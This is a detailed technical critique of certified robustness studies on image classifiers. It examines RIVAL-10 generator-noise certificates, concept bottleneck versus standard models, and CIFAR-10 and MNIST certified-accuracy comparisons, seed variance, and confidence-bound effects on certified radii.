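One control would replace z with a new random code and keep the label fixed. If the classifiers still gave the same answer almost every time, no amount of noise in the code could reveal much about the boundaries between classes. The opposite control would train a BigGAN on the ten classes without labels, so that the code had to determine the class. If the classifiers still tied, the separability explanation would be much stronger.

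### Was the noise too small?

Brock and colleagues draw each number in the code from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in the certificates had 1% to 30% of that standard deviation. A standard BigGAN code has 120 to 160 numbers, depending on image size, which typically puts two random codes 15 to 18 apart. The largest average radius on RIVAL-10, about 0.74, is roughly 4% to 5% of that distance.

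The same noise levels considerably lowered smoothed accuracy on the birds, so small noise alone can't explain the tie, unless the bird generator is much more sensitive to changes in its code.

The scale of the flip-rate tests is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues define ε as a limit on the total length of the change. In a code of 100 numbers or more, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 is at least ten times as long as a change of length 0.05. Yet the standard classifier changed 27.1% of its bird labels at ε = 0.05 and 24.0% at σ = 0.05, in a separate test on other inputs. At 0.10, the rates were 42.2% and 39.2%. Rates this close suggest that ε may instead have set the size of the change to each number.

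If so, the largest perturbation, ε = 0.8, was almost as large as the code. It would have replaced much of the picture's content while changing only about one RIVAL-10 label in 5,000. A fixed class label would explain that much more easily than distance from a boundary would.

The way the codes were drawn could matter too. Brock and colleagues found that BigGAN produces better individual pictures if the user redraws any number in the code that exceeds a threshold, but the pictures become more typical of their class and less varied. At the smallest image size, this raised the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes the pictures with confidence, from about 99 to as much as 206. Zhang and colleagues do not mention a threshold. If they used one, their test images were easier than BigGAN's full range, and the noise was larger relative to the codes. With a threshold of 0.5,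 the numbers in the code would have a standard deviation of 0.28, slightly less than that of the strongest noise.

To isolate the effect of noise size, researchers could draw codes without a threshold and raise σ to 1 and beyond. If labels then began to change, this would show that the original noise was too weak to reach the boundaries. There is some reason to expect this result, because the DenseNet-161 models began to separate at σ = 0.30.

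### What the two models have in common

Zhang and colleagues describe the shared ResNet-50 as pretrained but do not name the training data. Published ResNet-50 weights usually come from training on ImageNet. The RIVAL-10 photographs also come from ImageNet, as do the pictures Brock and colleagues used to train their main models. The test classes, the generator and the features may therefore all derive from ImageNet. A network that has learned to tell a Labrador from a golden retriever should have little trouble telling dogs from trucks, especially in pictures that imitate its training data.

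The DenseNet-161 results show that the tie doesn't depend on one particular network. Pretraining could still be a cause, since DenseNet-161 was probably pretrained on ImageNet too. The DenseNet results also show a small difference that the ResNet-50 results lack. At ε = 0.8, the standard DenseNet changed 0.16% of its labels and the bottleneck version 0.01%. The gap is three times the variation across subsets, but is only about one or two labels in a thousand.

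A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the 21,098 RIVAL-10 photographs would show whether the high scores depend on pretraining. Its lower accuracy would complicate the comparison, so it and the pretrained model should classify the same images. Another control would use different backbones for the standard classifier and the bottleneck. If their scores still matched, shared features could not explain the match.

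The agreement filter also makes the models look more alike, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many images it discards. On clean images, two models' accuracies can differ by at most the share of images on which they disagree. If they disagreed on 1% of the RIVAL-10 images, the filter would remove a gap of at most one percentage point in clean accuracy. It could remove a larger gap under noise, because the discarded images are likely to be close to a decision boundary.

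The filter can't be the whole explanation, because the bird images passed through it too and their labels still changed easily. Reporting the agreement rate would show how much the filter matters. If the generator uses class labels, researchers could also score every image against the label it was generated from, without the filter.

### Why the birds don't settle it

Scores were low on the 200 similar bird species and perfect on the ten dissimilar classes. This seems to support the separability explanation, but the two tests differ in much more than the similarity of their classes.

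| | RIVAL-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 200 |
| Generator | BigGAN | StyleGAN |
| Photographs per class in the dataset | about 2,600 | about 59 |
| Attributes in the autoencoder | all 18 | 15 of 112 |
| Highest reportable radius in latent space | about 2.5σ | about 2.4σ |

The last row differs because the procedure divides the permitted error among more classes for the bird data, so even a unanimous vote gives a slightly smaller radius.

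The generators probably matter more. StyleGAN usually works without class labels, so the code determines the species as well as the pose. Adding noise to the code could then turn one species into another. If the classifier correctly changed its label, the flip rate would count the change as a failure of robustness.

Attribute swaps have a similar problem. When Kulkarni and colleagues tested their autoencoder on a StyleGAN2 model of the birds, a swap produced the intended attribute only 10.5% of the time, far less often than on faces. Yet a single swap changed more than 40% of the labels in Zhang and colleagues' bird test. The two studies used different attributes, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but many of those labels probably changed because the swap altered the picture in unintended ways.

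A fairer comparison would change only the classes and keep the same generator, backbone, attributes and filter. For example, the same BigGAN could generate ten similar kinds of bird instead of the ten RIVAL-10 classes. The harder variants of RIVAL-10 come close to this design, and in them, adding similar classes raised the flip rates under noise in the code far more than adding dissimilar ones did. Similarity between classes therefore affects the scores, though a fixed class label or a pretrained backbone may also have helped produce the original tie.

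## Are CIFAR-10 and MNIST saturated for certified robustness in general?

The tie on RIVAL-10 arose when noise was added to a generator's code, whereas most studies of certified robustness perturb an image's pixels directly. Under pixel perturbations, CIFAR-10 is far from saturated, even though it has nearly the same ten classes as RIVAL-10. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is close to its limit under small perturbations, but only for networks trained for certification. Under larger perturbations, MNIST scores vary widely.

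### CIFAR-10 under Euclidean perturbations

Three recent studies report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at overlapping radii. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) classifies images by the features that a pretrained network computes from them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, but a diffusion model first removes the noise from each copy. The cleaned copies differ slightly from real images, so the method searches for the noise that misleads the classifier most and trains on the result. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyCAS, a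 network that adds random noise inside its layers and limits how much each layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

The table shows each method's certified accuracy in per cent at four Euclidean radii, using its best noise level for each radius. SmoothAdv is an older method that trains the base classifier on attacks against the smoothed classifier. It appears twice because two studies report different figures for it.

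| Method | Unperturbed | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original randomized smoothing | 75.0 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv, as listed by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 84.3 | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| SmoothAdv, as listed by Emmanouilidis and colleagues | 86.2 | 81.0 | 54.4 | – | 34.8 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 76.4 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |
| HyCAS | 85.4 | 70.1 | 56.7 | 44.3 | 36.8 |
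| Emmanouilidis and colleagues | 90.1 | 84.5 | 78.2 | – | 40.5 |

At every radius, more than 20 points separate the best method from the worst, and no score is near 100%. The ranking also depends on the radius, with Emmanouilidis and colleagues leading at 0.25 and 0.50 and Hedayatnia and colleagues leading at 1.00. Newer methods don't always score higher. HyCAS reaches 44.3% at 0.75, about ten points below the 2025 diffusion method.

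Some of these figures depend on an estimate where a certificate needs a proven bound. Emmanouilidis and colleagues fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features and assign an image to the class whose distribution fits best. The gap between the best and second-best fits determines how far the features can move without changing the prediction. To convert this into a distance between images, they need the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which is the most the encoder can stretch distances near that image. They estimate it with a sampling method called CLEVER, which doesn't prove an upper bound. If the true constant were twice the estimate everywhere, the radii would roughly halve, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.50 would fall from 78.2% to about the 40.5% now reported at 1.00.

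Dhar and colleagues report that HyCAS reaches 36.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.00 and 8.5% at 2.00, with σ = 0.25. At that noise level, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies supports a radius of only about 0.95, and a radius of 2.00 would take about 10¹⁶ unanimous copies, so these values can't come from the usual vote count. The paper also derives a second certificate, which divides the gap between the network's two highest outputs by four. This certificate is valid if the whole network can at most double a distance. The paper shows that each block meets this limit and concludes that a stack of blocks does too. That doesn't follow in general, because two blocks that each double a distance will quadruple it. If the network stretches distances more than the paper assumes, the second certificate gives radii that are too large.

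The diffusion results use a standard vote count, with 10,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001, but cover only 500 test images. Sampling error at that size is about 2.2 points, so the 2.7-point lead over SmoothAdv at 0.75 could be due to chance. The two SmoothAdv rows differ by nine points at 0.50, which is another reason not to rank methods by figures copied from other papers.

None of these problems makes CIFAR-10 look saturated. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran the diffusion methods under the same settings, and the scores still differ clearly. At σ = 1.00 and a radius of 1.50, a pretrained classifier reaches 8.8%, a classifier trained on ordinary denoised copies reaches 30.2%, and their own classifier reaches 36.0%. On unperturbed images, the classifier trained on ordinary denoised copies scores higher than theirs, 61.6% to 60.0%.

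Very large radii separate methods less well because many scores fall to zero. Some of these zeros come from the certification procedure rather than the model. For example, original smoothing with σ = 0.25 scores zero at a radius of 1.00 because the procedure uses too few votes to certify any model at that radius.

Other methods build networks with a proven Lipschitz constant, so they need neither noise nor sampling. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares several of these networks at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Even over this short range, the ranking of two older networks, SLL and AOL, reverses. SLL leads by 64.8% to 64.0% at the smallest radius, and AOL leads by 49.0% to 47.1% at the largest. The new LipNeXt network has the best score at the two smaller radii, but AOL beats it at 108/255.

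The certified accuracy of these networks also keeps rising with more training data, which would not happen on a saturated test. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that accuracy rises steadily as researchers add generated training images, and that one measurement on CIFAR-10 showed a gain of about 5% for each doubling of the training set.

### CIFAR-10 when every pixel can change

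Many studies instead limit the largest change to any pixel value. A limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so the Euclidean length of the change can reach 1.74, well beyond the radii in the table above.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares seven training methods under this kind of limit. The simplest, interval bound propagation (IBP), is a form of certified training that calculates a range of possible values for each layer. SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP and CC-Dist combine such ranges with training on attacked images. AD-CERT, the paper's new method, also trains the network to match the predictions of a second network trained to resist attacks. SortNet uses an architecture with a built-in Lipschitz limit. The table gives certified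 accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.26 | 93.80 | 55.99 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 98.40 | 93.68 | 63.61 | 35.34 |
| TAPS or STAPS, whichever is better | 98.52 | 93.95 | 64.21 | 35.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37 | 93.90 | 64.41 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | – | – | 64.60 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 98.53 | 93.98 | 65.08 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 98.14 | 93.40 | 56.94 | 40.39 |

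At 2/255, the scores span nine points. At 8/255, six of the seven methods score within 0.6 points of each other, which is close to the sampling error of about 0.5 points for 10,000 test images. This near-tie isn't saturation, because the six methods score only about 35% and SortNet scores almost five points higher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which introduced CC-Dist, leaves 8/255 out of one of its comparisons because Lipschitz-based methods are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. At 2/255, however, SortNet scores higher than only IBP.

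In principle, better networks could score much higher at 8/255, because neither the proofs nor the images limit the scores much. Attacks on the AD-CERT network left 36.69% of the images correctly labelled, so even a perfect verifier could add less than one point to its certified score of 35.84%. Yang and colleagues found the classes far enough apart for robustness at 8/255.

Small leads at 8/255 also depend on the details of a run. Melis and colleagues report 35.84% for AD-CERT in their main comparison and 35.60% in a second one. That 0.24-point difference is almost as large as AD-CERT's 0.32-point lead over CC-Dist. When they ran CC-Dist themselves with their own teacher network, its score fell from 35.52% to 34.55% at 8/255, and from 64.60% to 59.80% at 2/255.

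### MNIST at small and large radii

In the same comparison on MNIST, all six methods score between 98.14% and 98.53% at a limit of 0.1, and the top two differ by 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000. Melis and colleagues attribute their small gains to the simplicity of MNIST and the "already saturated performance" of existing methods. This description is fair at 0.1, since the AD-CERT network labels only 99.25% of unperturbed images correctly and its certified accuracy can't exceed that.

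At a limit of 0.3, the scores are again close together, between 93.40% and 93.98%, so the methods may have reached a common plateau. The test still has room for a better method, though. AD-CERT is correct on 98.85% of unperturbed images, almost five points more than its certified accuracy. The images also don't prevent a higher score, because the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured, 0.737, exceeds the 0.6 needed at this limit.

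The near-tie also depends on which networks are compared, because two networks can have nearly the same accuracy, even under attack, while one has high certified accuracy and the other almost none. The teacher network for AD-CERT kept 98.97% of its labels under attack at 0.1, slightly more than AD-CERT itself, which kept 98.55%. But the verifier couldn't prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and Melis and colleagues list its certified accuracy as approximately zero.

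The radius matters more under Euclidean perturbations. Hedayatnia and colleagues give MNIST results for several smoothing methods, again in per cent and at the best noise level for each radius. MACER, SmoothMix and Consistency are training methods designed to enlarge the certified radii.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original randomized smoothing | 94.6 | 82.6 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
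| SmoothAdv | 96.2 | 87.0 | 59.6 | 2.6 |
| MACER | 99.0 | 95.0 | 83.0 | 28.0 |
| SmoothMix | 99.0 | 96.9 | 88.3 | 33.5 |
| Consistency | 98.9 | 96.0 | 87.8 | 30.8 |
| Diffusion, pretrained classifier | 93.4 | 91.4 | 89.0 | 80.4 |
| Diffusion, Hedayatnia and colleagues (two search steps) | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 82.6 |

At the smallest radius, 0.25, the scores differ by less than six points, with three methods practically tied at 99% and the pretrained diffusion method last. At the largest, 2.25, they differ by 80 points, and the two diffusion methods are far ahead. A study that reported only the smallest radius would miss most of the differences and rank the methods in almost the reverse of their order for large perturbations.

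Some zeros in the detailed MNIST results, like those on CIFAR-10, come from a limit on the radius that the procedure can report. At σ = 0.50, the diffusion methods score about 87% to 90% at a radius of 1.50, but all score zero at 1.75, where SmoothMix scores 69.5%. With 10,000 copies per image, the largest radius that the procedure can report at this noise level is 1.60, so the zeros don't measure how robust the diffusion methods are at 1.75. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 1.91. The SmoothMix figure comes from its own paper and must have used more than 10,000 copies.

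The average certified radius on MNIST is saturated at the lowest noise level. At σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, the maximum reportable radius is 0.800, and the diffusion methods average 0.784 with a pretrained classifier and 0.789 with a fine-tuned one. These averages must exclude errors, because the fine-tuned classifier is correct on 94.4% of the images, which would limit its average to 0.755 if errors counted as zero. On the images it labels correctly, its average is within about 1.5% of the maximum. This is much like the tie on RIVAL-10, but the MNIST tie disappears at σ = 1.00, where the maximum is 3.20 and the certified accuracies spread out.

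### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's initial values and the order of the training images. Each network was a four-layer ResNet, trained in the ordinary way until test accuracy reached 99.4%. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, on the first 100 test images for each network, with five minutes per image to prove that no change within the limit could alter the label.

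| Largest change to a pixel | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' ordinary accuracy averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Accuracy was therefore saturated and could not distinguish the networks, but their certified scores differed by as much as 83 points.

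The choice of test images did not cause these differences. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. A second experiment, on photographs of the surface of Mars with and without frost, gave a smaller standard deviation across seeds, between 4.9 and 11.8 points, and weaker correlations between halves, as low as 0.311. But with only 50 images in each half, sampling error can reach about 7 points, enough to hide differences of only 5 or 6 points between seeds.

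The size of the MNIST variation depends on the perturbations that Le and Cao chose. They looked for a range in which the mean share certified falls from high to low, where differences between networks are clearest. All ten networks would score near 100% under a much smaller perturbation and near zero under a much larger one. The perturbations were below 0.01, compared with 0.1 in Melis and colleagues' tests, because ordinary training doesn't make networks easy to certify.

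An image also counts as uncertified when the program runs out of time. Some seeds may therefore have produced networks that are harder to verify but no less robust. Attacking the same images would help to distinguish these networks from less robust ones.

Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports confidence intervals. The largest improvements in those papers range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the highest standard deviation on either dataset. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are "likely unconvincing". Their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because most of the 11 papers use training methods designed for certification, and these methods' scores may vary much less between seeds. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the training for each method with different seeds.

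The experiment does show how misleading a single run can be. At a perturbation of 0.007, the difference between two networks from the same training method would have a standard deviation of about 41 points. Even averaging ten networks per method would leave a standard error of about 13 points in the difference between two methods. Measuring this variation requires training several networks with each method. Testing one trained network on several sets of images, as Zhang and colleagues did with their five subsets, doesn't measure it.

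## How were the harder RIVAL-10 variants built, and what did they show?

The two models looked equally robust on RIVAL-10, so Zhang and colleagues added new classes to the original ten and repeated their tests. Noise changed enough labels to compare the models when the new classes resembled the old ones, but almost none when the new classes were unrelated, unless the researchers also swapped many attributes. The bottleneck model did better than the other model with one backbone network and worse with another, so neither was better overall. Certified radii are also hard to compare across these tasks because adding classes lowers the highest radius the procedure can report.

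### Choosing the classes

Zhang and colleagues asked a large language model, identified in a footnote as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, for ten ImageNet classes close in meaning to the RIVAL-10 categories and ten distant from them. They added five or ten classes from either group to the original ten, which gave two tasks with 15 classes and two with 20. They kept the same 18 attributes, backbone and training procedure.

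The researchers then estimated how similar the classes were by measuring the Euclidean distances between class centres in ResNet-50 feature space. They found the centres by K-means clustering, which returns the average of a class's feature vectors when each class has one centre.

The classifiers under test also use ResNet-50 features. If two classes have nearby centres in those features, both the standard classifier and the bottleneck model are likely to confuse them. Adding such classes makes the test harder, but it doesn't show that they would be hard for a different network. There is some evidence that they would be, because DenseNet-161's labels also changed far more often under noise when the added classes were similar.

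Adding a class can bring a decision boundary closer to the pictures of the original classes, even though the pictures themselves don't change. Suppose noise makes a picture of a dog look slightly like a wolf. "Dog" is still the best label if the only alternatives are classes like cat, deer and truck, but adding "wolf" as a label may be enough to flip the prediction.

### Similar classes made labels less stable

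The table shows the percentage of labels that changed when Zhang and colleagues added noise to the generator's code. Both models use ResNet-50, and the standard classifier comes first in each pair.

| Added classes | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| 5 dissimilar | 0.46, 0.15 | 0.80, 0.33 | 1.03, 0.53 |
| 10 dissimilar | 0.17, 0.25 | 0.47, 0.61 | 0.59, 0.81 |
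| 5 similar | 5.96, 3.61 | 10.06, 6.94 | 11.71, 8.34 |
| 10 similar | 3.81, 3.40 | 8.01, 6.10 | 9.91, 7.37 |

At the same number of classes, flip rates were roughly 9 to 24 times as high with similar classes as with dissimilar ones. The number of classes mattered much less. Ten dissimilar classes raised the rates by less than one percentage point, and ten similar classes gave slightly lower rates than five, though this may be due to chance.

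The study's best evidence for the separability explanation comes from the bottleneck model's attribute scores. At ε = 0.3, noise moved these scores by an average distance of 1.28 on the original ten classes, 1.32 with ten dissimilar classes added and 1.29 with ten similar ones. The model changed 0.00%, 0.61% and 6.10% of its labels respectively. All three tasks use the same 18 attributes, so these distances are easier to compare than those for RIVAL-10 and the birds. About the same amount of movement changed many more labels when similar classes were added, as it would if the boundaries were closer.

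With five similar classes added, the bottleneck model's label-change rate was 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points lower than the standard classifier's across the three noise levels. Each rate has a standard error of 0.7 to 1.3 points, so each gap is about twice its standard error if the two models' errors are independent. Because both models classified the same images, their errors are probably positively correlated, and a paired test might give stronger evidence. The results at the three noise levels are not independent confirmations, since they come from the same two trained models.

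With ten similar classes, the bottleneck model's lead was only 0.4 to 2.5 points, at most 1.7 times its standard error under the same assumption. With dissimilar classes, it led by up to 0.5 points on five classes and trailed by up to 0.2 points on ten, and neither difference is convincing.

### The ranking depends on the backbone

Zhang and colleagues conclude that bottleneck models tend to lose stability more slowly as classes become more similar, and they recommend such models for tasks with similar classes. The ResNet-50 results are consistent with this, but the DenseNet-161 results for the same twenty-class task show the opposite.

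| Added classes and perturbation | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, bottleneck | DenseNet-161, standard | DenseNet-161, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 similar, ε = 0.3 | 8.01 | 6.10 | 6.68 | 9.95 |
| 10 similar, 7 attributes swapped | 17.65 | 13.14 | 10.08 | 16.30 |
| 10 dissimilar, ε = 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 10 dissimilar, 7 attributes swapped | 15.08 | 17.03 | 14.50 | 17.31 |

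With similar classes and DenseNet-161, the bottleneck model changed more labels than the standard classifier at every noise level and every number of swapped attributes tested. At seven swaps, the gap was 6.2 points, nearly five times the variation across subsets for whichever model varied more. With ResNet-50, the bottleneck model was more stable by 4.5 points on the same test. The results for the two backbones agree only on the task with ten dissimilar classes, where the standard classifier was more stable with both.

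The harder variants therefore separated the models, but they don't support a general recommendation to use bottlenecks for similar classes. Two backbones are too few to tell what causes the reversal. It could come from the network's architecture, from how well its features represent the 18 attributes, or from how that particular copy was trained. Repeating the test with several separately trained copies of each backbone would show whether the reversal persists.

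### How extra classes lower the maximum radius

Adding classes also makes every confidence bound used to compute the certified radii more conservative, because Zhang and colleagues allow each bound an error probability of 0.05/(2C), where C is the number of classes.

Suppose all 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label. The lower bound on p_A is then

(0.05/(2C))^(1/1000),

and the upper bound for every other class is one minus this number. The two-sided formula turns these bounds into the maximum reportable radius. The table gives the results, together with the largest number of attribute flips that the procedure can certify at ρ = 0.10.

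| Classes | Error probability per bound | Lower bound on p_A | Maximum latent-space radius | Maximum flips at ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00250 | 0.99403 | 2.51σ | 2 |
| 15 | 0.00167 | 0.99362 | 2.49σ | 1 |
| 20 | 0.00125 | 0.99334 | 2.47σ | 1 |

In latent space, the maximum falls by only about 1.5% when the number of classes rises from ten to twenty, but the differences between models near the maximum are also small.

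In concept space, a tiny decrease in the lower bound can reduce the number of certifiable flips by one. At ρ = 0.10, certifying two flips takes a lower bound above 0.99383, which a unanimous vote reaches only with twelve or fewer classes. The maximum is one flip at ρ = 0.05 and four at ρ = 0.20 for all three class counts in the table, so ρ = 0.10 is the only tested setting where the maximum depends on the number of classes.

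At ρ = 0.10, the published averages fall as expected, from about 1.8 flips on the original ten classes to below 1 on the variants. On ten classes, an image needs a unanimous vote to get a radius of two flips, because one dissenting vote out of 1,000 lowers the bound too far. The standard classifier's average of 1.834 therefore means that at least 83% of the images it labelled correctly had unanimous votes. Even if the added classes had not changed a single vote, those images would have dropped from two flips to one, and the average could not have exceeded 1.

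This drop is not evidence that the variants are harder, because a slightly larger sample would have avoided most of it. With 1,080 noisy copies per image instead of 1,000, a unanimous vote on a twenty-class task would again certify two flips.

Comparing two models on the same task is still fair, since both have the same maximum radius, but the lower maximum can hide differences between them. On a twenty-class task at ρ = 0.10, about 970 votes out of 1,000 are enough for a radius of one flip, and an image with all 1,000 votes gets the same radius. On the original ten classes, the first image would get one flip and the second would get two. This loss of detail matters more because Zhang and colleagues use ρ = 0.10 in the chart that summarizes their results.

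### What the certified radii show

DenseNet-161 gives the clearest comparison of latent-space radii. The table shows the average radius for the standard classifier and for the bottleneck model, along with the calculated maximum at σ = 0.30.

| Added classes | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.30 | Maximum at σ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0251, 0.0251 | 0.7420, 0.7523 | 0.754 |
| 10 dissimilar | 0.0247, 0.0247 | 0.7261, 0.7091 | 0.742 |
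| 10 similar | 0.0243, 0.0238 | 0.7035, 0.6670 | 0.742 |

At σ = 0.01, both models stayed at the maximum radius when ten dissimilar classes were added. Their radii fell from 0.0251 to 0.0247 only because the maximum fell, so this variant is as saturated as the original test. With similar classes, both models fell below the maximum and their radii differed by 0.0005, two and a half times the variation across subsets.

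At σ = 0.30, the standard classifier has the larger radius on both twenty-class tasks, although the bottleneck model was ahead on the original ten classes. The gap is 0.0170 with dissimilar classes and 0.0365 with similar ones, about five and six times the variation of whichever model varies more. So at this noise level, even the task with dissimilar classes can distinguish the models.

Part of each drop comes from the lower maximum. At σ = 0.30, going from ten classes to twenty reduces the maximum by about 0.012. The standard classifier lost 0.016 when the researchers added dissimilar classes, so the lower maximum accounts for about three quarters of its loss. The bottleneck model lost 0.043, and the lower maximum accounts for only about a quarter of that. If we ignored the lower maximum, the standard classifier would appear to have lost far more robustness than it did.

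The original ten-class results are a poor baseline for ResNet-50. Their average radii were about 2.46σ, below the 2.51σ for the DenseNet-161 models, possibly because of a stricter confidence setting. This 0.05σ difference is larger than the effect of adding ten classes, so a variant could appear to give larger radii than the original test even if its images were harder to classify.

Comparing similar and dissimilar classes at the same class count avoids this problem. Both tasks then have the same maximum, backbone and attribute list, so similarity is much closer to being the only difference. The tasks still include pictures from different new classes, and each is filtered separately for images on which the models agree. A stricter comparison would use the same pictures from the original ten classes in every task, so any additional label changes would have to come from the new labels and the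 retrained classifiers.

### Revised certificates

An earlier version of the paper reported far larger radii for the variants. With five dissimilar classes and σ = 0.01, the ResNet-50 bottleneck model had an average radius of 0.0703, or 7.03σ. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies can't support a radius this large at the stated confidence. The factor of 7.03 matches Φ⁻¹(1 − 10⁻¹²), which suggests the calculation replaced a unanimous vote share of 1 with a number just below 1 and didn't apply a confidence bound.

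The earlier certificates for attribute flips were even further from the revised ones. With five dissimilar classes and ρ = 0.05, the earlier averages were 13.26 and 13.36 flips out of 18, while the revised procedure can certify at most one flip. The earlier averages are close to 13.5, the number of attributes for which noise has an even chance of altering none (0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5). That calculation suits noise that hides attributes. In the revised paper, Zhang and colleagues explain that certificates for hidden attributes don't directly apply to flipped ones, and they use a different proof.

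These errors affect the radii much more than the smoothed accuracies, which depend mainly on the votes. The accuracies in the earlier version are therefore still informative about the ResNet-50 models. The table gives them in per cent, again with the standard classifier first.

| Added classes | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dissimilar | 99.2, 99.5 | 98.8, 99.1 |
| 10 dissimilar | 98.6, 98.7 | 96.3, 94.9 |
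| 5 similar | 90.1, 92.6 | 89.0, 91.4 |
| 10 similar | 90.9, 93.4 | 88.1, 91.7 |

Similar classes again lowered the scores much more than dissimilar ones did. The bottleneck model was more accurate on both tasks with similar classes. With ten similar classes, it led by 2.6 points at ρ = 0.10 and 3.6 points at ρ = 0.20, about four to five times the variation across subsets. With five, it led by about 2.5 points at both settings, but the variation was larger, reaching 2.0 points at ρ = 0.10. With ten dissimilar classes, the standard classifier led by 1.4 points at ρ = 0.20.

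### Does greater stability bring larger radii?

Zhang and colleagues caution that the more stable model doesn't consistently get larger certified radii. The revised results for a fifteen-class variant at ρ = 0.05 seem to illustrate this, since the bottleneck model kept more of its labels but had almost the same average radius as the standard classifier.

But these averages exclude each model's errors. Over all inputs, the more stable model also has the better certificates.

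The DenseNet-161 results were similar. At σ = 0.30, the model with the larger average radius also had the lower flip rate at ε = 0.8 on all three tasks. This was the bottleneck model on the original ten classes and the standard classifier on both twenty-class tasks. The main exception was the task with ten similar classes at σ = 0.10, where the bottleneck model had the higher flip rate but a slightly larger radius (0.2313 against 0.2294). That gap is smaller than the standard classifier's variation of 0.0030.

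Stability and certified radii could still diverge for good reasons, because a radius depends on how the votes around each image are distributed. A model that loses a few votes on every image may have small radii but perfect smoothed accuracy, while one that loses many votes on a few images may have large radii but imperfect smoothed accuracy. The results on the variants don't clearly show such a divergence, because the apparent one could come from averaging over only the correctly classified inputs.

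### Reducing the cost of extra classes

The penalty for adding classes comes from the statistical method, so a better confidence interval can reduce it. Delattre and colleagues propose an interval that divides the permitted error among groups of classes. They designed it for datasets such as ImageNet, where splitting the error among 1,000 classes makes each bound very loose. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the maximum radius with 1,000 classes and 1,000 noisy copies would be only about 2.31σ.

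The procedure, which they call the class partitioning method, works as follows:

1. It classifies an initial batch of noisy copies and counts the votes for each class.
2. It puts the winner in one group, the runner-up in another and all other classes in a third.
3. If the third group has more votes in total than the runner-up, it takes one or more classes out of that group and gives each its own group. It repeats this until the remaining group is no longer the larger of the two.
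4. It classifies a fresh batch of copies and calculates a lower bound for the winner and an upper bound for every other group.
5. It divides the permitted error by the number of groups and calculates the radius from the winner's lower bound and the largest upper bound among its rivals.

Grouping is safe because no class can be more likely than its group as a whole, so an upper bound on the group's total probability also applies to each class in it. As in ordinary randomized smoothing, the second batch has to be new.

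If the initial votes are unanimous, the procedure needs only three groups, whether the task has ten classes or twenty. Each bound then has an error probability of 0.05/3, and the maximum radius is 2.64σ for every variant. Part of this gain comes from calculating one bound per group instead of two per class. At ρ = 0.10, a unanimous vote would certify two flips on every task, and the sudden drop between twelve and thirteen classes would disappear.

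The gain is smaller when the prediction for an image is less certain. In a twenty-class task with σ = 0.25, suppose the top class gets 900 votes, the runner-up gets 60, and the other 40 are spread among the remaining classes. Partitioning into three groups raises the radius from about 0.31 to about 0.32. If the runner-up had only ten votes and the remaining 90 were spread thinly, the procedure would have to create more groups and would lose some of its advantage.

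Delattre and colleagues show with a counterexample that calculating bounds for only the winner and runner-up, with half of the permitted error for each, can break the guarantee. The sample determines which class appears to be the runner-up, and another class may have a higher true probability but fewer votes by chance. A valid procedure has to allow for that class as well.

Partitioning removes most of the statistical penalty for adding classes, but the radius still has a maximum. Two models with unanimous votes would still get the same radius.

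### Attributes that may not fit the new classes

The 18 attributes are the same in every variant, so any difference between the variants comes from the classes. But attributes that suit the original ten classes may describe some new ones badly.

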